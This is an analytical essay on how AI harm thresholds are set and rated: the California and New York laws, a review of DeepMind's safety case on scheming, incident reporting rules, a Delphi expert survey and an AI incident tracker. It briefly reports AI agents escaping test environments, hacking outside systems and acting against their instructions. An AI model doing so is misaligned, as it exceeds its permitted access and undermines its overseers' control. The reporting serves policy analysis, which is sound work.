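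### How 100 became 50

California's first attempt, a 2024 bill called SB 1047, had a threshold of "mass casualties", with no number specified, or $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and wrote that any Californian rules "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He objected to which models the bill covered, not to the amount of harm.

SB 53 followed in 2025. In July, its harm threshold was more than 100 people or more than $1 billion, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). By the committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), the number of people had fallen to 50. That analysis lists many ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents, but the list omits this change, which made the bill broader.

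The committee explained that the bill covers weapons, autonomous crime and escape from control because these used to require expert knowledge, and advanced AI may remove that barrier. But in discussing the definition, it gave no reason for the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion.

New York's move from 100 to 50 has a clearer history. The original RAISE Act set its threshold at 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damages, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Polk, another law firm, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul approved the Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it more in line with California's law. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

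Both states kept the dollar threshold at $1 billion but halved the number of people, which doubled the implied price of a life from $10 million to $20 million. No published explanation suggests that anyone intended this.

AI companies had harm thresholds before the states did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, both state laws, require large developers to publish frameworks of the kind that some companies already had, but they did not adopt the companies' dollar figures. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 and OpenAI's first framework, three months later, both mentioned hundreds of billions of dollars, at least 200 times the sum in the state laws.

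OpenAI says it set a high threshold because the most severe risks should get "attention commensurate with their magnitude". This reason explains why the number is large, but not why it is thousands of people rather than hundreds or millions. The company now has to work with two thresholds. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, it kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

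Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions of the models and developers it covers, but this review doesn't include the definition of "catastrophic risk," which contains the harm threshold. From 2028, the New York office that administers the RAISE Act can recommend any change to that law. Inflation will slowly lower the $1 billion threshold in real terms until somebody changes it.

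No drafter appears to have publicly tied any of these numerical thresholds to a particular disaster, though past events may have influenced them.

### A review without a definition

Missing definitions make it harder to check whether a model is safe. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. Six outside reviewers spent about one day a week for three months examining it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, report that the reviewers found no definition of "severe harm" in the safety case.

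A DeepMind paper described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and deliberately left the exact threshold open. It excluded harms that happen regularly, such as fatal car crashes, and included the permanent destruction of humanity's future. For harms between these two extremes, the paper held that society, not the company, should decide which count as severe.

This modesty has some justification, because few people would want an AI company to decide alone how many deaths are acceptable. But excluding regular harms confuses size with familiarity. Seasonal influenza kills hundreds of thousands of people worldwide each year, yet it would not count as severe by that test. Barrett and colleagues also point out that nobody can review a claim about severe harm without knowing what counts as severe. Since society has not agreed on a threshold, they think DeepMind should have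 stated its own.

They therefore built a definition from the RAISE Act and a risk scale from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises on protection against terrorism and other threats.

| Source | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss |
| NPSA, "severe" | 101–1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties | Billions of pounds |
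| Barrett and colleagues | 100–1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties | More than $1 billion |

The reviewers quoted the New York numbers correctly, but they called the state law a New York City law and wrote "catastrophic harm" where the statute has "catastrophic risk". They left out the requirement that a model have helped with a weapon, committed a crime or escaped control. They also cited a version of the Wikipedia article from February 2026, when the signed law still had the number 100. The governor signed the amendment a month later.

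The reviewers took the death threshold in their definition from Britain and the dollar threshold from New York. An incident that killed 80 people would count as catastrophic under the New York law, if the other conditions held, but would not count as severe under the reviewers' definition. The implied dollar value per life falls from $20 million under the law to $10 million under their definition. Their range of 100–1,000 deaths, read literally, would also exclude an incident that killed 5,000. The reviewers can't have meant that, and an appendix to their paper has "greater than 100" instead. The upper limit is left over from the British scale, where a higher level begins at 1,000 deaths.

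Barrett and colleagues' definition of severe harm mattered when they disputed DeepMind's claim that an AI model would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause it. Their counterexamples were two ordinary mistakes, the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 and a 2012 software error at the trading firm Knight Capital, which sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. That loss is less than half of their own threshold, so the Knight Capital case doesn't meet their definition. The CrowdStrike case does, because the Cyber Monitoring Centre put it in a category that starts at £1 billion for Britain alone.

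### Copying a number or drifting towards it

New York copied California's threshold, and the reviewers copied part of New York's. Neither is anchoring in the strict sense. New York's legislators wanted to match California's rule and were not estimating anything, and a single definition helps companies that work in both states. If California changed its number to 75, New York would have a good reason to follow.

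The reviewers, however, needed to know how much harm a safety case for use inside Google should rule out, and agreeing with New York did not help with that. They took their numbers from a law on which companies must publish documents and report incidents, and from a scale for protecting British sites. This was reasonable as a stopgap, since they had no better numbers and explained where theirs came from. It is still close to anchoring, because they used numbers made for other purposes.

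Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to assess the risks, and how rigorous the evidence must be, before reading the developer's assessments, so that the developer's view doesn't bias them. But they began their definition of severe harm with the literature. Writing down their own thresholds before looking at the law would have shown how far the published numbers moved them.

Copied numbers can also look like independent agreement. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the review all use $1 billion, but New York aligned its law with California's, and the reviewers took the sum partly from New York. The thresholds for the number of people harmed better show how much disagreement there is, since they range from one death in the EU Act to thousands of people at OpenAI.

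### Agents outside their test environments

AI agents acted outside their test environments several times in 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model got into external systems during an internal cyber test. In December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of agents breaking out of test environments and hacking other systems.

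The incidents caused little measured harm, but they were informative about risk. They showed that models could get past barriers their developers had relied on, and that the developers had misjudged either the barriers or the models.

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, and New York will require it within 72 hours. Four kinds of event qualify. Three of them need actual harm:

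- stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that lead to death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, which means more than 50 victims or $1 billion
- loss of control that causes death or bodily injury

An agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone meets none of these. In the remaining kind, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour doesn't count. Lawyers would have to judge whether a cyber test is that kind of evaluation, and whether an agent that slipped through a gap in its test environment deceived anyone.

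The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have covered more incidents. It included any theft of model weights, with or without injuries, and any loss of control that caused financial or property damage. An agent that forced another company into an expensive clean-up might well have qualified. Legislators then limited several categories to incidents that cause harm, according to the committee's September analysis. The nuclear event scale, by contrast, also grades events that only weaken protections.

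A fair defence of harm thresholds is that they describe the disaster a law is meant to prevent, while capability levels are supposed to give the warning. This partly worked at OpenAI, which reported possible critical cyber abilities in Astra on 7 August. Later that month it paused its largest planned training run of one kind, tightened the limits on its test systems and began another revision of its framework. But OpenAI itself decided how to respond, and a regulator who relied on reports of deaths and damage would have learned little from the law.

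*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) has a scheme that seems better suited to such cases. It rates hypothetical losses of control by severity, meaning how many people they affect and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to stop. An agent that does little damage but hides in other companies' networks for months should score low on severity and high on persistence.

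In practice the scheme can't show this yet. Stix and colleagues searched 130 works and found 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to price. They used the estimated cost as a stand-in for severity and then, because the scenarios rarely had enough detail, used the same estimate for persistence. Each scenario therefore has the same score on both axes, and the second axis adds no information. The score runs from 0 to 100:

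score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

where $550 trillion is their estimate for human extinction. Each tenfold rise in cost adds about 6.8 points. An escaped agent that cost $10 million to deal with, to take an invented figure, would score 47, almost halfway to extinction. The scale is useful for plotting very different disasters on one page, but a reader who takes the scores as proportions will be badly misled.

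Stix and colleagues call the mildest events "deviation" and end that category at $1.4 billion, or a score of 62. Unlike most of the drafters, they explain where their number came from. They took a 2011 American homeland security threshold and raised it for inflation. The source had several thresholds, including $100 million for floods, earthquakes and attacks on physical infrastructure, and they chose the highest, $1 billion for cyber attacks on data. With the $100 million figure, the boundary would have been a score of 55.

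Each of the 12 imagined scenarios cost at least $30 billion, so all of them fall above the boundary. Last year's and this year's real incidents would fall below it, in a category that Stix and colleagues describe as relatively easy to contain.

### Ten incidents put to the test

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, looked for such gaps more systematically. They wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten incidents. Events such as help with a weapon of mass destruction, stolen model weights or a developer's loss of control lead to escalation at once, whatever the harm. This follows the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox. Most other incidents have to reach level 4 on a five-level severity scale and spread across borders to be escalated.

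| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored cyber espionage with AI help; sexual deepfakes made without consent; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian-funded influence campaign; poisoned model data |
| Alert other countries | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an autonomous agent that worked against its instructions |
| Discard | An alleged plot to make the poison ricin; military targeting; a failure to pass on a credible warning |

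The autonomous agent is the closest of the ten to the escapes from test environments. It led to an alert rather than escalation, although loss of control is on the list for immediate escalation. The outcome evidently depends a lot on what the rater counts as loss of control.

The deepfake case shows how a severity scale can miss harm that accumulates. At its peak, the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 deepfake images an hour. Gomez and colleagues thought that each image might rate 2 or 3 and that all of them together should rate 4 or 5. But when they compared the case with the numbers in the scale's level descriptions, it reached only level 3 in several categories of harm, and the scale had no way to combine the categories. The case was still escalated, so their view of its seriousness must have outweighed the level descriptions.

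The test shares this weakness with the scale. Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged which results were right. They didn't apply SB 53 or the EU Act to the same incidents step by step, and their criticism of those laws comes mostly from reading them. They also wrongly state that SB 53 counts a theft of model weights if it causes property damage, but the enacted text mentions only death and bodily injury.

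One complaint about SB 53 is justified. Its threshold applies to "a single incident", so many small harms with the same cause never add up to a large one. The July draft covered a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would have allowed some of them to be added together. The Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires European financial firms to combine related computer failures that share a cause. Its thresholds include 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and €100,000 in losses. SB 53's financial threshold is thousands of times higher, and losses below it don't trigger a report on financial grounds.

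Some harms are ongoing and can't be reported as separate incidents. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. An incident threshold for this kind of harm would be exceeded either constantly or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest that regulators treat such harms as banks treat fraud, by setting a tolerable rate and reacting when the actual rate rises above it. The first published figure would be the obvious starting point for that rate. A regulator who starts from 500,000 people may see 550,000 as a small increase without asking whether 500,000 was tolerable.

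## What happened when 272 experts rated AI risks on one written scale?

In the Delphi study that Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026, the panel used a single five-level scale to rate how much harm each of 24 AI risks might do by 2030. This gives more detail than a legal threshold, which only separates harms that trigger a duty from those that don't.

### Recruitment, rounds and results

Experts needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions to qualify. The team invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other panelists volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. The panel of 272 came from 37 countries, but 79% lived in Europe or North America and 68% were men. Many of the panelists are also among the paper's 188 authors.

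The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. They include unfair discrimination, fraud, and "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI skills such as deception, weapons design and self-copying. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among the five levels to show how likely each level was. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new safeguards, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and companies take cost-effective steps. They answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November, after seeing the group's responses. Two hundred and fourteen people completed all three rounds.

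These five risks had the highest average level under business as usual. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | Mean level (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
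| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality, and none fell below 5%.

These chances can't simply be combined. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But Saeri and colleagues warn that the outcomes are probably correlated, since one disaster could involve several of the risks, and they didn't ask the experts for a combined chance.

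### Two ways into the top level

The word "catastrophic" is doing a lot of work in these results. The scale has ten columns for different kinds of harm, and three of them look like this:

| Level | Name | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2 | Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Election interference |
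| 3 | Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1–100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 | Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 | Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that hosts the study's results. That rule makes sense only if each level is roughly as severe for one kind of harm as for another. Level 2 evidently doesn't meet that condition, because it treats interfering in an election as equal to losing $10,000.

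The scale's columns were not designed to be compared with one another. Saeri and colleagues adapted the scale from a harm framework by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, and from levels that Simon Mylius wrote for rating AI incidents. CSET had left severity for later versions of its framework. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, wrote of his scale, "We do not assert equivalence between harm levels across categories". He meant each column to measure severity only within its own kind of harm.

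Comparing deaths with dollars shows how far apart the columns are. Economists make this comparison using the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their chance of dying by one in 100,000, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for 2025.

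At $14.2 million per death, the $100 billion threshold for level 5 is equivalent to about 7,000 deaths. But the deaths column reaches level 5 only above a million deaths, which would be equivalent to $14.2 trillion. A disaster therefore has to be 142 times worse to count as catastrophic by deaths than by money. The gap is about 14-fold at the thresholds for levels 3 and 4.

The American dollar value for a death is too high for a worldwide estimate, because people in poorer countries have less money to spend on safety. But the death and dollar thresholds for the scale's top level would be equivalent only if each death were valued at $100,000, less than a hundredth of the American value.

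The 2010 earthquake in Haiti killed more than 100,000 people, by most estimates, and did about $8 billion of damage, so it would be "severe" on this scale. The Fukushima accident would be "catastrophic" because it cost $166 billion by one estimate, although radiation killed very few people, if any.

### How the $100 billion was chosen

The catastrophic level originally began at $10 billion of damage. Six experts who tested the survey before the study, thinking aloud as they went, found this too low compared with the other levels. Some risks also already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, Saeri and colleagues noted, citing an estimate for cybercrime, and research on global catastrophes usually starts at $100 billion or more. They raised the threshold to $100 billion.

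So a known harm did help to set this scale, but in the opposite way from Chernobyl. The designers of the nuclear scale used Chernobyl as an example of the top level, whereas this team raised the top level so that a harm already happening would not reach it. The same objection applies to Google DeepMind's exclusion of regular harms from its "severe" ones, because a familiar loss of $10 billion is as large as an unfamiliar one.

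The change left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level. Saeri and colleagues knew this but decided that a sixth level would burden the experts more than it would help. At least one panel member asked which level to choose for a loss of that size. Any expert who rounded such a loss up was in effect still using the old threshold.

Raising the threshold didn't keep existing harms out of the top level either. The question asked about harm over five years, whereas California's AI law counts only harm from a single event. Some commenters used a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, apparently $100 billion divided by five, and concluded that AI-enabled scams and cyberattacks had already passed it. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic on this scale, even if society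 as a whole were flourishing.

Experts also had to guess what to compare the harm with. One described a statistical estimate of kidney function that performs worse for some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that the patients' insurance wouldn't cover. The expert asked whether the rating should count all the deaths or only those that would not have happened without the estimate.

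The 21.5% chance of "catastrophic" harm therefore combines the answers of experts who had deaths in mind with those of experts who were thinking of money, privacy or democracy, so it isn't a 21.5% chance of a million deaths. The published figures don't separate these answers, and Saeri and colleagues suspect that some experts focused on money because it is easy to count.

They also say that the 10% line is only a convenient mark for comparing risks. "Small changes in the rubric anchors could shift individual domains across the threshold", they write, where "anchors" are the level descriptions. False information could be on either side of the line even without such a change, because its confidence interval starts at 8.9%.

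The paper's conclusion is less cautious, calling a 10% chance of catastrophe unacceptable under most risk-governance frameworks. The two examples it cites come from American agencies that manage dams. Those agencies worry mainly about people drowning, while an event can rate as a catastrophe on the experts' scale without killing anyone.

### What the mean level hides

The study also ranks risks by mean level. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the formula:

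mean level = 1×p₁ + 2×p₂ + 3×p₃ + 4×p₄ + 5×p₅

where p₁ is the share of points on level 1, and so on. A risk that is certain to do level 3 harm has a mean of 3. So does a risk with an even chance of level 1 and level 5. Counting only deaths, a certain level 3 means at most 99 of them, while the even chance means an expected toll of more than 500,000.

MIT FutureTech's own example has the same problem. It gives a risk 20% on level 1, 30% on level 2, 30% on level 3, 15% on level 4 and 5% on level 5, for a mean of 2.55. A risk with 45% on level 2 and 55% on level 3 has the same mean. This second risk would be expected to kill at most 54 people, while MIT FutureTech's example would be expected to kill at least 50,000, nearly all of them because of the 5% on level 5.

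Averaging is less misleading on a scale with even multiples, such as the British one, where the threshold for deaths rises fivefold at each level, but the multiples here are very uneven. For deaths, the threshold for level 4 is 100 times that for level 3, and the threshold for level 5 is 10,000 times that for level 4. For money, the multiples are 100 and 1,000.

The published ranking depends on whether risks are ordered by mean level or by chance of catastrophe. Competitive dynamics has a slightly higher mean level than power centralisation (3.49 against 3.47) but a lower chance of catastrophe (16.6% against 18.0%). The confidence intervals overlap so much that neither order is reliable. The mean levels for dangerous capabilities and false information differ by only 0.05, yet the panel thought a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was about 1.7 times as likely as one from false information.

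The mean also makes safeguards look weak. Pragmatic mitigations lowered it by at most 0.53, which would be a 15% fall for dangerous capabilities. But they cut the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12%, a 44% fall. If most of the expected harm comes from the top level, 44% is much closer to how much the safeguards would reduce harm.

Saeri and colleagues deserve credit for letting experts divide 100 points among the levels. An expert who could choose only one level could not have recorded both a likely, mild outcome and a small chance of disaster. Anyone can download the points and calculate a better summary than the mean.

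A panel average hides disagreement. An average of 20% could mean that everyone gave a catastrophe a 20% chance, or that a quarter of the panel said 80% and the rest said zero. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophic harm, when the average was about 14%. Saeri and colleagues report that the panel disagreed most about the extremes, and that disagreement was greater for risks without historical base rates, such as AI pursuing goals of its own. For cybercrime, experts could start from past losses.

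### Did the experts anchor?

Every expert used the same scale, so the study can't show whether the $100 billion threshold affected the ratings. To test that, the team would have had to give a random half of the panel a different threshold. Only the six pilot testers saw the $10 billion version.

The rounds gave the experts many possible anchors. Before revising their answers, they saw histograms of the group's ratings, other people's comments, and summaries of those comments written by a language model. For the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, the summary included one expert's view that models could complete 40 to 80 hours of engineering work on their own by 2030. The survey also filled in each person's previous answers, so leaving them unchanged took no effort.

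If experts' answers moved towards the group's, the cause could be anchoring or learning. One expert raised the severity of competitive dynamics after reading comments about how a race could lead companies to cut corners on safety. Delphi studies exist to spread good reasons like this for changing a rating. Anonymity also removes the pressure to agree with somebody famous. But the experts saw the reasons and the group's numbers together, so we can't tell from the study which of them changed a rating.

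Each expert's rating for one scenario could also have anchored their rating for the other. A panel member rating overreliance on AI noticed that the chances shifted by only about five percentage points between the scenarios, and wondered how much cognitive bias went into choosing such a round number. Someone who subtracts five points from the business-as-usual figure isn't really estimating how well the safeguards would work.

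The team did try to avoid some anchors. It described the mitigations in a single sentence, without figures such as a percentage of GDP that might have skewed answers. As a result, experts may have imagined quite different policies. The team also rejected a three-year horizon because it might have tied experts too closely to what AI can do now.

The level descriptions don't name any past disasters, but the experts' comments mention several. One expert wrote that developers would want to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island". Another counted the Boeing crashes, which involved automated flight software, as deaths from opaque AI. A third compared AI cyberattacks with earthquakes, which people can't prevent but can learn to rebuild after. Saeri and colleagues published only a selection of comments, so readers can't tell how common these comparisons were or whether they changed any ratings.

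### Can the ranking be right if the percentages are wrong?

Saeri and colleagues say their percentages summarise "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They trust the panel to compare risks because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. They also think the rounds removed disagreements that came only from misread definitions. They admit that specialists tend to rate disaster as more likely than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

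A bias that raises every rating equally would leave the ranking of risks unchanged, much as the starting figure left the ranking of causes of death unchanged in the 1978 experiment.

The bias may not affect all the risks equally, for two reasons. The easier way to reach the top level raises the ratings of risks that mainly cost money, such as fraud, more than those of risks that mainly kill. Different people also rated different risks. The 34 people who rated environmental harm had chosen it as an area of expertise, so they may care unusually strongly about it, and nobody knows whether they worry more or less than the 84 who rated weapons and cyberattacks.

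One question avoided both problems by asking every expert to choose, from all 24 risks, up to three that concerned them most, without using the scale. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, and power centralisation came second, with 23.5%. Both are also near the top of the severity ranking, which gives that ranking some support. However, overreliance on AI came eighth among the concerns and only 20th by severity. When choosing their top concerns, experts may have given more weight to harms that the scale measures badly, or to harms that had been in the news.

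Comparisons with forecasters support the panel's estimates less than they seem to. Saeri and colleagues say that the estimates agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, and cite a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. That question's threshold for deaths is a thousandth of the panel's, and its threshold for losses is twice the panel's. Agreement to within an order of magnitude is also a loose standard, since any chance from about 2% to 100% is that close to 21.5%.

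Forecasting tournaments, including the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, produced much lower estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, from 0.01% to 0.35%, but they defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths. If harm follows a power law with a tail exponent of 1, an event 800 times as large is 800 times as rare, so the panel's 21.5% chance of a million deaths would imply a 0.03% chance of 800 million. The tournament estimates could therefore be consistent with the panel's, but they would also be consistent with a true risk several times lower than the panel's estimate, so they are little use as a check.

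### A language model as the rater

The MIT AI Incident Tracker applies a closely related scale to incidents that have already happened. It takes reports from the public AI Incident Database, and a language model rates the severity of each incident. The tracker covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* Psychological harm, damage to knowledge and child sexual exploitation were added to the scale, which now has 13 kinds of harm, according to the Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*.

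Mylius, who built the original tool, had the model work in two steps. It first summarised the reports and listed the harms, then rated their severity from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. This keeps a journalist's comparison with Chernobyl, for example, away from the rater, a protection that human panels rarely have. Even so, his spot checks suggested that the model's severity ratings were one or two levels away from a human's for about 20% of incidents.

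The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) later compared models with people more carefully. Two reviewers independently read the reports on ten incidents and rated each incident for ten kinds of harm, then agreed on final ratings. The update tested how closely eight models matched those ratings.

The measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

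The agreement score weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings, so 1 against 4 counts nine times as much as 1 against 2. Perfect agreement scores 1, and chance agreement scores 0. The two reviewers scored only 0.31 on severity, which researchers conventionally call "fair". They scored 0.56 when they sorted the same incidents into the risk classes of the EU's AI Act.

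The experts could have agreed on most ratings and still had a kappa of 0.31. Suppose two people each rate 100 harms, putting six at level 3 and the rest at level 1, but only two harms get a 3 from both. They agree on 92 of the 100 harms, yet kappa is 0.29. In a case like this, the low kappa comes from disagreement about the few serious harms, which matter most.

Several models matched or beat the reviewers' score of 0.31, so the MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the tracker's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to that between two independent experts. A score of 0.31 is a low bar, and ratings that two people have discussed and corrected are easier to match than one person's first attempt. Haiku 4.5, one of the models that beat the reviewers' score by the most, was the least consistent, giving the same answer on repeated runs only 69% of the time across all the tasks. The initiative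 calls the test a pilot and plans a larger one.

In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from the tracker. For direct financial loss, 1,166 were rated 1 and ten were rated 5. On the Delphi scale, those ten would each have cost $100 billion or more. Either the tracker's top level starts at a much smaller loss, or the model overrated some of the ten.

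Giudici and colleagues argue that severity ratings only put harms in order, so the steps between levels shouldn't be treated as equal. To respect this, they score each kind of harm by the area under a curve of rank against the cumulative share of incidents. But they space the ranks evenly, so with ratings from 0 to 5, the area equals the mean level divided by six, plus one twelfth. Environmental harm, which is almost always rated 1, scores 0.2499, and the formula gives 0.25. The score therefore sorts harms in the same order as their mean levels.

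The tracker can't yet show whether the panel's forecasts are right. The experts rated harm over five years, but the tracker rates incidents one at a time, so it leaves out harms that build up over many events, such as lost jobs. A million small frauds could add up to a forecast catastrophic loss even if the tracker rated none of them above "minor".

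## Can past disasters be used in ratings without distorting them?

The simplest remedy is to tell raters about the bias. Lichtenstein and colleagues tried this in the last of their five experiments on causes of death, in which students judged how many times more people one cause killed than another. Thirty students first read a warning that people overestimate dramatic, well-publicised causes and that they should try to resist this, while 22 others got no warning. The warned group did no better. Diabetes, for instance, killed 95 times as many Americans as syphilis. The warned students put the ratio at 9.7, which was closer than the 2.4 from an earlier experiment but still about ten times too low.

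In a second version, 56 students saw 19 pairs that earlier students had badly misjudged, along with the old average answers, and tried to improve on those answers. Students who got the warning improved 53.8% of the answers, and those who didn't improved 52.4%, about what random changes would achieve. The old answers may themselves have acted as anchors. The students also knew which causes people overestimate but could not tell by how much.

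This warning was about memorable events, not about numbers seen first, but warnings about anchoring did no better in the replications by Röseler.

Other kinds of help look more promising. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports that debiasing, a loose term for any attempt to reduce a bias, weakened anchoring in the preregistered experiment with 1,968 people. The pooled research in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* also suggests that debiasing helps. But *A Guide to the Literature on Anchoring* describes the effect as resistant to interventions, and Bystranowski and colleagues, quoted by Palo Alto University, thought the data on debiasing in legal cases too scarce to base policy on. These findings could be consistent if telling people about anchoring does little unless they are also given something to do about it.

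One such technique is to consider the opposite. In an experiment by Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), German car experts valued a used car after hearing a high or a low price. When they first had to give reasons against that price, the gap between the high-price and low-price groups' valuations shrank by about two thirds. The technique came from the theory of selective recall, which has since done badly in replications, but the technique might work for other reasons. Someone who rates the hospital dosing software after reading about Bhopal could list reasons why its toll would be far lower. This helps only if the rater knows which disaster is influencing the estimate. Nobody seems to have tried the technique with hazard ratings.

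### Asking for the extremes first

Specialists in expert elicitation try to design the questions so that anchors have less influence in the first place. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on risks in food, sets out one approach, the Sheffield method, in EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014). Up to eight experts meet with an elicitor, a specialist in asking such questions, and go through these steps for each unknown quantity:

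1. The group reviews the evidence without discussing likely values.
2. Each expert privately writes down a lower and an upper limit, and would be extremely surprised by a true value outside them. The elicitor proposes the lowest and highest of these as the group's limits.
3. Each expert privately writes down a median, the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below. Two more values, the quartiles, then split each half into equally likely parts.
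4. The elicitor fits a probability curve to each expert's numbers and shows the curves to the group.
5. The experts discuss why they differ, then agree on a median and quartiles that an impartial observer could reasonably hold after hearing them all.

The elicitor asks for limits first because experts who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The elicitor also avoids mentioning numbers. For example, asking for the chance that more than 10% of animals have a disease suggests that 10% is plausible, even to an expert who was sure the figure was below 5%.

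Limits can also mislead. EFSA warns that inexperienced experts tend to put the median halfway between them. If the limits for the dosing failure are 3 and 3,000 deaths, the halfway point is about 1,500, which is "catastrophic" on the British scale. But when the upper limit is many times the lower one, a midpoint based on multiples often makes more sense. Here that midpoint is only "moderate", at about 95 deaths, which is roughly 32 times the lower limit and 1/32 of the upper one.

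If the group settles on a median of 100 deaths and quartiles of 33 and 300, a standard bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives these chances:

| British level | Deaths | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 8 or fewer | 6% |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | 23% |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | 38% |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | 26% |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | 8% |

The experts never have to decide what "significant" means, so a past disaster can't change how they use the word, though it can still change how many deaths they expect. If all of them take the worst accident they know of as the upper limit, asking for that limit first won't help. But one expert who imagines something worse is enough to raise the limit the elicitor proposes.

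The order of the questions is based mainly on reasoning from laboratory research. EFSA concedes that most of that research used non-experts, many of them psychology students, and that groups that reach a consensus can become overconfident.

The method is also slow. EFSA allows at least a full day for one quantity, and two days for four to six once the experts have had practice. At the faster rate, the 24 AI risks in the Delphi study, each under two scenarios, would take 16 to 24 days. EFSA's training courses now include a semi-formal version that an existing working group can use (Sahlin, 2024, *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*).

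### Private estimates before discussion

The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is cheaper because experts can take part by email. They give private estimates, compare them with the other experts' estimates, discuss the differences and then give a second private estimate. The organisers average the second estimates and don't ask for a consensus. For each quantity, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how sure they are, as a percentage, that the true value lies in that range.

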